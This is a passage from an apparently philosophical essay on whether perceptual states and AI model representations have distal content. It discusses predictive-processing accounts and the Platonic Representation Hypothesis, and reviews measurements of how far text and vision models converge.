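Senses can also agree on a cause that isn't there. When a ventriloquist speaks with still lips and moves a puppet's mouth, the audience hears the voice come from the puppet. The worked example shows how this could happen, since the flash shifted the beep's estimated position from 4.7 degrees to about 3. The two senses then agree more closely than their original signals did, but the extra agreement comes from assuming a common cause, so it can't be evidence for one. A test based on agreement therefore has to compare the channels before they influence each other.

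The same kind of mistake can happen with touch. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time, and many participants start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The experiment in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* varied the delay between seen and felt taps and the amount of visual noise. Participants' sense of owning the hand changed with both, and a Bayesian model could fit the changes by treating seen and felt taps that were close together in time as evidence of a common cause. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* lists other illusions that the same approach has explained, including one in which beeps change how many flashes people see.

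In both illusions the signals do have a common cause. The ventriloquist produces the voice and moves the puppet's mouth, and the experimenter moves both brushes. The brain is wrong about where the two causal paths separate. It infers a talking puppet, or a touch on a rubber hand, when the common cause is a person one step further back in the causal chain. A correlation between two senses is therefore better evidence that a common cause exists than of what that cause is.

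Further evidence can correct such mistakes. If the puppet falls silent whenever the ventriloquist takes a drink, a model that includes the ventriloquist will predict better. But in the rubber-hand experiments, the illusion can persist even though people know that the hand is rubber. This weakens Gładziejewski's first argument a little, since a model that posits a false cause can keep predicting well enough under the conditions that a system meets.

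These cases also suggest that perceptual content is distal. The voice and the movements of the puppet's mouth did coincide, so the audience's perceptual states would be accurate if they represented only that coincidence. We call the experience an illusion because it seems to be about where the voice comes from. A sceptic could reply that the perceptual states contain no error, and that the mistake is in the belief people form about the puppet. The illusion therefore supports distal content only for people who already accept that the perception itself is mistaken.

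### Does a better model have distal content?

Hohwy's first account of content, in 2013, relied on statistical dependence. Kiefer summarizes it in *Surprise and Misrepresentation* as the view that a state represents whatever it shares the most information with on average, over all conditions. If you see a dog in a field at night and take it for a sheep, the sheep hypothesis reduces your prediction error at the time. But on average that hypothesis shares the most information with sheep, and using it for dogs will lead to errors later. For Hohwy, misperception is inference that reduces error in the short term but undermines its reduction in the long term. Kiefer objects that a single mistake might never cause a later error. Hohwy accepts this and is tempted to say that a misperception is an inference that *would* or *might* cause errors.

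Kiefer also raises the distality problem, which is that a state should share the most information with its nearest causes because every link in a causal chain adds noise. Hohwy replies that a state high in the hierarchy may covary better with a well-hidden cause than with the rapidly changing states of the sense organs. If the model placed the cause too near or too far away, its errors would increase in the long run, so the system "triangulates" on a cause at the right depth.

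This resembles the balloon argument, and it does rule out any momentary state of the retina. But a state high in the hierarchy can't share more information with a cat than with the whole stream of input through which the cat affects it. The argument therefore picks out the cat only if the whole stream isn't a candidate, which is the same difficulty the ten retinal patterns raised earlier. Hohwy says that his reply depends on emphasizing how a model *describes* its causes and not just what it covaries with.

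Kiefer and Hohwy developed that idea in their joint paper as a structural theory, in which the correspondence is between a generative model and the causal structure of the environment. The parts of the model get their content from their places in the whole. A dot on a map stands for a town because of its position relative to the roads and rivers, not because it looks like one. Similarly, the hypothesis *dog* has its content because it makes barking more probable, is itself more probable in some settings than in others, and so on. It will usually covary with dogs, but on this account the covariation results from having the right structure and is not the source of the content.

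To measure misrepresentation, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Let q be the brain's quick estimate of what is present and p the answer that its own generative model would give if the brain could work it out exactly. The divergence is the sum, over all hypotheses h, of

q(h) × log(q(h) / p(h)).

For example, if the quick estimate gives 80% to a sheep and 20% to a dog, but the exact answer is 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) = 0.33, using natural logarithms. This is an *internal* measure, because it compares the brain's estimate with the brain's own model. Kiefer and Hohwy also define an *external* measure, which compares the model's probabilities with the probabilities that actual causes produce. The brain can use only the internal measure, but Kiefer and Hohwy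 expect it to track the external one over time, because the model keeps learning from input that the world causes.

They considered a simpler measure, which compares the input a model predicts with the input it receives. They rejected it because two very different networks of causes could, in principle, produce the same pattern of inputs, though they think the chance of this is negligible in practice. The same objection applies to their internal measure, because two people with different causal models could each have an internal divergence of zero even if only one of the models was right about the world.

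The external measure can tell these people apart, but to use it an observer must already know which hypothesis goes with which condition in the world. She compares the probability the model gives to a *sheep* hypothesis with the real probability of a sheep. So the measure shows how accurate a state is once its content has been settled. Kiefer and Hohwy would say that overall structural resemblance settles the content. But they also hold that the world's regularities are implicit in complex correlations within the input, which is why a brain can learn them. A model whose structure matches the world's will therefore also match something in the input, and one can still ask why it represents dogs and not those correlations.

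Unlike a catalogue of inputs, a model with common causes includes a variable for the balloon in addition to variables for the sight and the sound. This variable matches a single thing in the world, but only a relation between signals in the input. The model also implies that moving the balloon will shift both signals and that a prism will shift only one. These are still predictions about input, but they depend on treating the balloon as separate from its effects. This favours the view that the model describes causes beyond the input, but doesn't establish which causes. Kiefer and Hohwy say that structural representations must first of all stand for *hypothetical* worlds, and a world in which something else played the role of balloons would fit the same model. Kiefer suggested earlier that external causes explain how a model came to be as it is, while its internal relations fix its content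 now. This doesn't obviously help, because it leaves the actual causes out of what fixes the content.

Kiefer and Hohwy's treatment of the disjunction problem has a similar gap. They point out that a system with a single *dog-or-sheep* hypothesis would have to fit one bell curve to the sizes and faces of two kinds of animal, so it would predict worse than a system with two hypotheses. This is a good reason to learn the difference between dogs and sheep, but it doesn't explain why an existing hypothesis is about sheep alone when the system sometimes applies it to dogs at night.

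### Behind the senses

A more general worry applies to all of these proposals. A predictive system corrects its model only by comparing its predictions with sensory input. If it has no other access to the world, it's hard to see how its states could be about anything beyond that input.

Hohwy accepts that the brain can't get outside the skull to compare its hypotheses with the world, and he concludes that perception is indirect. But he denies that this leaves the brain free to believe anything, because the world produces the input and so determines which predictions fail. He mentions a 1938 thought experiment by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach about people who can never leave the cube they live in. Birds outside cast shadows on its translucent ceiling and, by way of mirrors, on one of its walls. The people can notice that the shadows move in pairs and infer that each pair has a single cause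 outside the cube.

This is a good answer to a sceptic who asks whether the people in the cube could have reason to believe in things outside it. They could, for the same reason that a matching flash and beep can be evidence of a single event. But the people in the story can already think about birds, or at least about objects beyond the walls, and they use the inference to decide whether to believe in them. A theory of content has to explain how a system could have states about such objects at all.

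In *Of Bayes and Bullets*, Anderson rejects the picture of the brain as a prisoner. If we had access only to the nearest cause, we would have access only to the chemicals at the last synapse, not to the retina. Nobody wants to say that we perceive those chemicals, so being nearest in the causal chain can't be what makes something perceptible. This weakens the objection from seclusion, which gives sensory input a special status that its place in the chain doesn't justify. But this argument alone gives no reason to choose the dog over the input.

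Anderson also criticizes Hohwy's interpretation of the hierarchy. If the brain represents what it predicts, and each level predicts the level below, then the most straightforward conclusion is that each level represents the level below. Kiefer and Hohwy reply that a signal can have the function of anticipating nearby activity and still have a content that depends on its place in the whole network, much as a word can have a grammatical role in a sentence and also refer to something. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on their account of how the whole network gets its content, so it can't independently support that account.

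Andy Clark, another philosopher who defends predictive processing, puts more emphasis on action. According to Anderson, Clark holds that nervous systems embed us in the world rather than cut us off from it, and that prediction serves to guide action. Anderson agrees with much of this but thinks Clark retains too much of the idea that the brain reconstructs an outside world from limited information, and so ends up with Hohwy's problem. Anderson would give up that idea. On his view, content emerges only in the interaction between an organism and its environment, and Bayesian updating helps adjust the organism's behaviour. He compares this updating to using Bayes' theorem to aim artillery, where the computer sets the gun correctly without believing anything.

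Anderson's comparison was meant to show that Bayesian updating doesn't need beliefs, but it also suggests a way out of the seclusion. The computer receives only data, yet whether the shell hits depends on where the target is. An animal likewise predicts its input, but it also has to eat, as the frog does. A teleosemantic theory could use this standard of success, which goes beyond the input, to say what the animal's states are about. Prediction error doesn't supply that standard, since a system could reduce it to zero without affecting anything outside. Advocates of active inference object that much current AI only predicts and never acts on what it predicts. For such a system, an account of distal content would have to find the standard somewhere else, such as in the purposes of the people who trained it.

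## The platonic representation hypothesis and the argument from convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) try to explain why networks trained on different kinds of data might come to arrange items in the same way. They compare networks by their *kernels*. A network's kernel is the table of similarities between every pair of items it encodes, so two networks can have the same kernel even if their embeddings differ.

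The first part of the hypothesis is that networks become more alike as they get larger and better, whatever kind of data they learn from. The second is that they are approaching a statistical model of the reality behind the data, meaning a model of which events occur and which occur together. The first part could be true without the second, because two models trained on the same data might become more alike just by getting better at picking up its quirks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, this is why agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is stronger evidence.

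The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. The training data correspond to the shadows, and the ordinary world corresponds to what is outside the cave. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, take the name more seriously and find five claims in the original paper: that models share a structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it represents reality at its most fundamental level. They accept the first and reject the last. The question of distal content doesn't depend on the last claim, because a state can be about dogs whether or not dogs are fundamental.

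### Why networks might grow alike

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence, and the first comes from having many tasks. A network that only has to tell dogs from boats could do fairly well by looking for water. If it also has to tell dogs from wolves and judge how far away they are, fewer encodings will work. As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more of 19 visual tasks were also more similar to one another.

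Another pressure toward convergence comes from capacity. If a training objective has a best encoding, two small networks may both be unable to form it and settle on different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to reach it. The remaining pressure is a bias toward simplicity. A very large network could produce the right outputs in a needlessly complicated way of its own, but deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size.

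These pressures could plausibly make two vision models grow alike. They don't explain why a vision model should come to resemble a text model, because the simplest good encoding of photographs needn't resemble the simplest good encoding of sentences. Ramidi and Scharp make the related point that the pressures explain why shared structure might increase, but not why there is any in the first place. To explain that, Huh and colleagues need to assume that photographs and sentences come from the same world, and their formal argument works out what would follow from this assumption.

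### The formal argument

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" imagines a world of discrete events, Z = z₁, z₂, …, drawn in sequence from an unknown probability distribution. An *observation function* turns each event into data, such as an image or a sentence. The paper assumes that this function is one-to-one, so an event always produces the same image, and no other event produces that image.

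In a made-up example, every event is the appearance of a dog, a leash, a boat or an anchor, and each of the four makes up a quarter of all events. Someone tabulates 400 pairs of events that happened close together in time, with the earlier event in the rows and the later one in the columns.

| | Dog | Leash | Boat | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Leash | 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
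| Boat | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Anchor | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

If the events in a pair were unrelated, every cell would contain about 25, because 0.25 × 0.25 × 400 = 25. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of two events compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [Pr(a, b) / (Pr(a) × Pr(b))].

Using base-2 logarithms, the PMI of a dog and a leash is log(30/25) = 0.26, and the PMI of a dog and a boat is log(10/25) = −1.32. Mohammad and Hirst explain in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* that a value near zero means two events occur together about as often as chance would predict, and a value well above zero means they are strongly associated.

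A *contrastive learner* is a network that learns to tell genuine pairs, whose members occurred close together, from random pairs. It encodes each member of a pair as a list of numbers and measures the similarity of the two lists by their dot product, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Training pushes this similarity towards the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine.

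Suppose that the training data contain two genuine pairs for every random one. A dog and a leash are 1.2 times as common among genuine pairs as among random ones, so the odds that such a pair is genuine are 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. The logarithm of 2.4 is 1.26, which is the PMI plus 1. The 1 comes from the two-to-one mix and is the same for every pair. An ideal learner would therefore have these similarities:

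| Pair | Observed | Expected by chance | PMI | Similarity | Angle between embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and dog | 50 | 25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0° |
| Dog and leash | 30 | 25 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 51° |
| Dog and boat | 10 | 25 | −1.32 | −0.32 | 99° |

Replacing each event with the photograph that it alone produces doesn't change the counts or the PMI, so an ideal learner given only the photographs learns the similarities in the table. An ideal learner given only captions learns the same similarities, provided that each event has its own caption.

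The two learners may still use different coordinates. If one gives two items the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), their dot product is 7. A quarter turn changes the embeddings to (−1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the dot product is still 7. Since the similarities fix only lengths and angles, the ideal image model and the ideal text model have the same kernel, and their embeddings differ at most by a rotation, perhaps with a reflection. (If they trained on different mixes of genuine and random pairs, their similarities would also differ by a constant.)

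The argument assumes unlimited data and perfect training. It also assumes that embeddings with the required similarities exist, which isn't always true. With equal numbers of genuine and random pairs, the 16 similarities in the example would have a negative sum, which the dot products of a set of embeddings can't have. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable embeddings exist if the world is smooth enough. They admit their condition is somewhat strict but doubt that convergence requires an exact match.

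### A theorem for other networks

Most language models learn by predicting the next token rather than by sorting genuine pairs from random ones. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a similar result for joint-embedding predictive architectures. Such a network learns to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing, while another part of the training objective stops it from giving everything the same embedding. If an image network and a text network train separately on pairs of views that are related in the same way in the world, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, the two networks will agree up to rotation. If the pairs are related in different ways, a second theorem limits how far apart the embeddings can be. In 300 randomly generated miniature worlds, the actual difference never exceeded 18%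 of that limit.

The result depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Two photographs of a scene from different positions share the scene but not the viewpoint, while two crops of one photograph share both. A network trained on crops may therefore learn to encode viewpoint. A caption doesn't determine viewpoint, so no rotation can match that part of the network's embedding to a text model's. Balestriero and LeCun think next-token prediction has the same weakness, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share an author's choice of words as well as a subject. They suggest this is why language models' representations only partly match those of vision models.

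Training a network on two photographs of one dog is a little like acquiring a perceptual constancy, and it gives the network the kind of history that Schulte's theory requires. But the information that both photographs show the same dog comes from whoever assembled the pairs, not from the network.

### The colour illustration

To check the idea on real data, Huh and colleagues compared how colours relate to each other in images and in language. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most 4 pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs and calculated the PMI of their colours. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and measured the distances between their embeddings in two language models, one contrastive and one trained to predict missing words. They turned each set of distances into a three-dimensional layout, then rotated, scaled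 and if necessary flipped it to fit a standard colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. All the layouts were roughly the same. The language half follows an earlier study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that models trained on text arrange colours much as people see them.

This result is striking for models that have never received an image, but it supports the formal argument less directly than it seems to. Huh and colleagues compared the layouts by eye. They calculated the image layout from pixel counts, so the illustration shows that photographs contain this structure, not that a vision model learns it. The two kinds of co-occurrence also seem to have different sources. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours because light and surfaces change gradually, while "red" and "orange" may occur in similar sentences because people use them to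 describe similar things. The formal argument requires the same events to produce both kinds of co-occurrence, and it isn't clear what those events would be.

### Where observations are not one-to-one

Real observations are rarely one-to-one. Huh and colleagues point out that the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the apple is red or green, while a photograph can show it. Suppose that writers in the four-event world used the single word "gear" for leashes and anchors. Dogs would occur with gear in 40 pairs, against 50 expected by chance, which is a PMI of −0.32. Boats would have the same PMI with gear. An image model would still put leashes closer to dogs than to boats, but a text model could not, because the text would not distinguish leashes from anchors.

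Huh and colleagues concede that their mathematics holds strictly only for one-to-one observations. Language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that two models agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and each model's capacity. As a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Text and vision models agreed more when the descriptions were longer, as the weaker hypothesis predicts.

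However, people had written those descriptions about those same images. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who thinks the hypothesis is wrong, told Quanta Magazine that the pictures and captions in Huh and colleagues' main experiment also contained very similar information by design. He thinks most data can't easily be translated this way, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

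Ramidi and Scharp object that much text and many images aren't observations. No dragon ever caused the word "dragon", yet the word is close to the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. One could reply that the relevant events are people telling stories about dragons. The model would then fit, but the event that produces the word would not be what the word is supposed to be about.

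### Agreement between separate systems

In the experiments with flashes and beeps, one person received both signals. Her brain could compare them, and this changed where she heard the beep. Two unimodal models don't exchange information, so only an outside observer can find out that they agree. To check for agreement, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the kernels.

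The observer usually relies on such pairs to know which items to compare. In the four-event world, swapping dogs with boats and leashes with anchors would leave the table of counts unchanged, so the kernels alone couldn't show whether an embedding in the text model corresponds to the image model's dog or its boat. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the averages and correlations within each set of embeddings never reveal the right rotation, but that a modest number of pairs does. (In general it takes as many pairs as the embedding has dimensions, though finer structure can sometimes reveal the rotation without any.)

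Huh and colleagues connect this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind, on gaining sight, could recognize by sight the shapes he knew by touch. Their hypothesis suggests that he couldn't at first, but would need only a little visual experience to learn how sight and touch fit together. They cite a study that found roughly this in children who were born blind and later gained sight.

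Agreement between two models that never interact is in one way a better test of distal content than agreement between the senses. In the ventriloquist illusion, vision and hearing agree partly because the perceptual system assumes that the sight and the sound have a common cause, and separate models can't come to agree in that way. But because the models never interact, their agreement also has no effect on how either one works, so it can be evidence about their content but can't help determine it.

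The flash and the beep also come from a single event, whereas most of the dogs in a vision model's photographs are not the dogs described in a language model's training text. The formal argument allows for this because it requires only that the two datasets have the same co-occurrences. The shared cause would then be a regularity, such as the fact that dogs often wear leashes, and not any particular dog. In this respect, the models are more like two laboratories that reach the same theory from different samples than like two senses. Huh and colleagues draw this comparison when they relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

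### From convergence to distal content

Huh and colleagues don't set out to give a theory of content. An argument from their hypothesis to distal content needs further steps, and it could go like this:

1. A text-only model and a vision-only model agree in structure.
2. The channels through which they learned are independent.
3. The best explanation of the agreement is a common cause.
4. That common cause is the world, meaning things such as dogs and leashes and the ways they go together.
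5. Tracking the world in this way is enough for a model's states to be about it.

It would follow that at least some states of both models have distal content.

Premise 1 needs a criterion of agreement. The formal argument predicts that entire kernels will match, but two models might place the same items closest to a dog and differ on everything further away. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that models converge only in such local neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) traces some of the conflict between studies to differences in the strength of their measures. The premise also needs a baseline, the score that two unrelated models would get.

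The independence in premise 2 has to mean that the common cause screens off the text and the photographs from each other. Once we know how often dogs and leashes go together in the world, learning how often they do so in photographs should not help us predict how often they do so in text. The text and the photographs must still be correlated overall, because otherwise there would be no agreement to explain. The screening-off condition excludes image models trained on captions, for instance.

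Premise 3 requires the agreement to be unlikely without a common cause. But the agreement could also arise because text depends directly on photographs, as when someone writes a caption while looking at a picture, or because of how people build the networks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason like humans and favour designs that suit the available hardware, and that both habits could make models alike.

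Premise 4 requires the channels to separate at dogs and leashes themselves, not at a later point such as human experience of them. The layout of colours in the illustration, for example, matches how colours look to people. Ramidi and Scharp accept a common cause but describe it as the structure of the world *as we experience it*, and *Reality and Practice* explains the agreement through human practice under physical constraints. The formal argument doesn't settle this, because Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. If that is all events are, the mathematics shows that the models share a statistic with each other but not with the world. The premise therefore requires events to be states of the world that cause the data.

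Premise 5 needs a theory of content. Landau and Keren think that to apply one to these models, researchers would have to identify which parts of a model carry content, how those parts contribute to its success or failure at a task, and how later parts of the model use them. The comparison with natural records shows why something like this is necessary. A very cold summer can leave a narrow ring in a tree and a distinctive layer in a glacier hundreds of miles away. The two records formed independently, and they agree because they have a common cause, the weather. But they carry information about the weather without representing it, just as smoke carries information about a forest fire without representing it.

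## How far text-only and vision models agree

Premise 1 of the argument from convergence is that a text-only model and a vision-only model agree in structure. Several groups have measured how far they do. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what they measured. One group finds that the models agree about which items are close together but not about the overall layout, while another finds the reverse.

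### Counting shared neighbours

Most of the studies use the *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score*. Researchers give pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, they list the k other items with the most similar embeddings in each model. The item's score is the fraction of the k items that appear in both lists, and the score for the two models is the average over all items.

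Here is a made-up example with six items. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each model encodes an item as a single number.

| | Wolf | Dog | Cat | Leash | Anchor | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Text model | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 10 |

The image model puts the leash with the other objects, and the text model puts it near the dog. With k = 2, the lists of neighbours are:

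| Item | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the text model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, leash | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Leash | anchor, boat | dog, cat | 0 |
| Anchor | leash, boat | boat, leash | 2 |
| Boat | anchor, leash | anchor, leash | 2 |

The models share 9 of 12 neighbours, a score of 0.75. Two unrelated models would be expected to score 0.4 by chance, because each list contains 2 of the 5 other items. In general, the expected chance score is k/(n − 1) for n items and lists of k neighbours.

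The score depends heavily on k. With k = 1, only the cat and the boat have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score falls to 0.33, against 0.2 by chance. With k = 5, every list contains all the other items, so the score is 1 for any two models. The score also ignores distances, so at k = 2 it would still be 0.75 if the text model put the boat and the anchor a thousand units further away.

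Two other measures use every pair of items, however far apart. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how closely the two models' tables of similarities vary together after subtracting the averages, and it gives most weight to the few directions along which the items differ most. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) ranks all the pairs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings, which gives 0.72 for the six items above.

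### The scores from 2024

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions and set k to 10. A network produces an embedding at each layer, and nobody knew in advance which layers of the two models would correspond. So they compared every layer of the vision model with every layer of the language model and reported the highest score.

The scores rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, but they reached only 0.16, where the maximum is 1 and chance is about 0.01 (10/1,023). At best, the two models shared an average of about 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

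"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that centered kernel alignment (CKA), the first measure tried, showed only a very weak trend towards alignment, even between models trained on the same kind of data. The trend became clearer as the comparison was restricted to smaller neighbourhoods. The paper defends this restriction by suggesting that it may not matter exactly how similar a model takes unrelated things to be, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That seems fair if the aim is to find out whether models learn similar concepts. However, the paper's formal argument predicts that the similarities between unrelated things will match too, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the theory makes.

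### What unrelated models would score

The chance level for shared neighbours is easy to calculate (0.01), but other measures have no simple baseline. Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models can get higher scores for reasons unrelated to agreement.

The first reason is width, the number of numbers in an embedding. Suppose that two networks encode 1,024 items as unrelated random numbers. Any one number in the first network's embeddings will still correlate slightly with any one number in the second's, by accident. CKA in effect adds up the squares of these accidental correlations, and a wider network supplies more of them. If the embeddings have widths d₁ and d₂, and each number has a variance of 1, the expected total for n items is

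d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1).

For widths of 768 and 3,200, that is about 2,400. CKA then divides by each network's own variation, but this only partly cancels the effect. The CKA of two unrelated networks grows roughly with the ratio of width to the number of items, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the 2024 comparison. Neighbour scores largely avoid this problem because k/(n − 1) doesn't depend on width.

The second reason is depth, which also affects neighbour scores. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 have 288 pairs of layers to compare, and with an 80-layer language model there are 960. The highest of 960 scores tends to be higher by chance than the highest of 288, so deeper models look more alike when researchers report only the highest score.

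Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions. They assign captions to pictures at random, which destroys any real relation, and then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. With 200 shuffles, they sort the 200 results together with the real one and take the 191st of the 201 as a threshold, t. If the real score s is above t, the calibrated score is

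(s − t) / (1 − t),

and otherwise it is zero. A raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.13 if the threshold is 0.20, and 0.26 if the threshold is 0.05. So two pairs of models with the same raw score can differ by a factor of two.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from the models' width and depth, but that the growing agreement about neighbours is real. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agree about which items are close but not about how close they are. The researchers call their weaker hypothesis "Aristotelian"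 because it concerns relations among things rather than a single shared form.

The trend toward greater agreement as models improve mostly disappeared, but models can agree without that trend, and a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Shuffling is also a weak baseline. If two captions both contain the word "dog", a language model may place them close together because they share a word, and a vision model will place the two pictures close together because they both show dogs. Shuffling destroys this match along with everything else, so a calibrated score above zero shows that the two arrangements are related, but not how much of the relation comes from what the language model learned.

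### Larger pools of pictures

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, including Alexei Efros, the sceptic mentioned earlier, asked whether 1,024 items are enough. They kept the original items but used each model to find those items' neighbours in much larger pools, up to 15 million pictures and captions from the web. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained on pictures without captions or labels, and OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model.

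In a small pool, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. When the pool grew to a million items, the average similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and for captions from 0.50 to 0.76. A larger pool also gives the two models more room to differ. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption that mentions the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they count as a mismatch.

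At k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when k was always 1% of the items, the score hardly changed.

Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that the agreement is coarse, and a simple calculation shows why. Two models could sort items into the same 100 equally common categories but order the items within each category in unrelated ways. In a pool of about 1,000 items, each category has about ten members, so an item's ten nearest neighbours would be nearly the same in both models. In a pool of 15 million, each category has 150,000 members, so the two models' lists of ten would almost never overlap.

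| Pool | Members of each category | Score at k = 10 if the models share only the categories | Measured score at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 10 | close to 1 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 150,000 | 0.00007 | 0.008 |

If k is 1% of the pool, each list covers the whole category, and the imaginary models score close to 1 whatever the pool's size. The real models score lower but follow the same pattern. As the pool grows, their score falls sharply if k is fixed and holds steady if k is a fixed share of the pool.

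Even at the coarse level, the real models agree only weakly, scoring 0.135 where the imaginary ones score nearly 1. In the largest pool, however, their score is more than a hundred times what shared categories alone would produce, which suggests that they also share something finer. This higher score may not mean much, because Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches in the larger pools were near-duplicates that their filters had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels to one side.

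A score of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, which is less than one in a million here, but it is still below 1%. It is evidence that the representations partly agree. The hypothesis was that they converge on one representation, and Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

### Is the collapse real?

Finding the same ten items among millions is a hard test, but models trained on the same kind of data do much better than one might expect. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 as the pool grew to a million items, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These comparisons favor high scores because each pair comes from one family of models. When Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with the image half of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, the score was lower but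 still much more stable than the scores between pictures and text.

They also tried larger models and models from other families, and chose the best layers separately for each pool size. In another test, they replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words written by one of Google's Gemini models. These raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the pool grew.

The same pattern appeared with video and sound. Koepke and colleagues compared a language model with a video model and an audio model, using 100,000 captioned clips for video and as many captioned recordings for audio. Agreement fell as the pools grew when k was fixed, but held steady when k was 1% of the pool. In small pools, stronger language models agreed slightly more with the video model but no more with the audio model, perhaps because the sound captions were so short. Gröger and colleagues had also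 found that stronger language models had higher neighbour scores with video, but only with the two larger video models they tested.

Some drops in the score clearly don't reflect real disagreement between the models. When Koepke and colleagues used up to 12 generated pictures for each caption, the vision model's nearest neighbours were often other pictures generated from the same caption, while the language model's neighbours had to be different captions. The score at k = 10 dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, but RSA and CKA barely changed, so the two models' overall arrangements were about as similar as before. Koepke and colleagues treat the drop as a limitation of the score.

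Part of the collapse in the web-scale pool may have the same cause, since many web captions would fit many different pictures. The comparison with same-modality pairs can't rule this out, because two language models get the same information from the same captions, whereas a picture usually shows much that its caption leaves out. Testing whether the models really organize things differently requires giving the language model more of what is in the picture.

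### Longer captions

Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model describe each picture from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, at several lengths, from under 15 words to over 1,000. Agreement between language and vision models rose with length at first but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. It remained much lower than agreement between two vision models or two language models. If missing information were the whole problem, agreement should have kept rising until it matched that between two vision models.

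The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. Text and vision models reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA, which counts the order of every pair equally. To locate the difference, Koepke and colleagues reduced each model's embeddings to the few directions along which the pictures varied most. RSA between the vision model and the language model was 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Adding the other directions hardly lowered the agreement between two vision models or between two language models, so those directions weren't noise. Vision models seem to arrange the details in one consistent way and language models in another.

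Koepke and colleagues use the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick perceives heat gradients and a bat perceives echoes, and their worlds overlap only in part. On this view, text and vision models also have partly overlapping Umwelten, which share broad categories.

Relative to how well vision models agree with each other, text and vision models agree about as well within classes as between them. When ranking pictures within a single class, such as pictures of one breed of dog, they reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, compared with 51–58% for all pictures together. When Koepke and colleagues averaged each class into a single point and compared only the classes, RSA was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 that the least similar pair of vision models reached. The within-class result fits less neatly with the idea that text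 and vision models agree about categories and differ about details, because they should then agree least within a single class.

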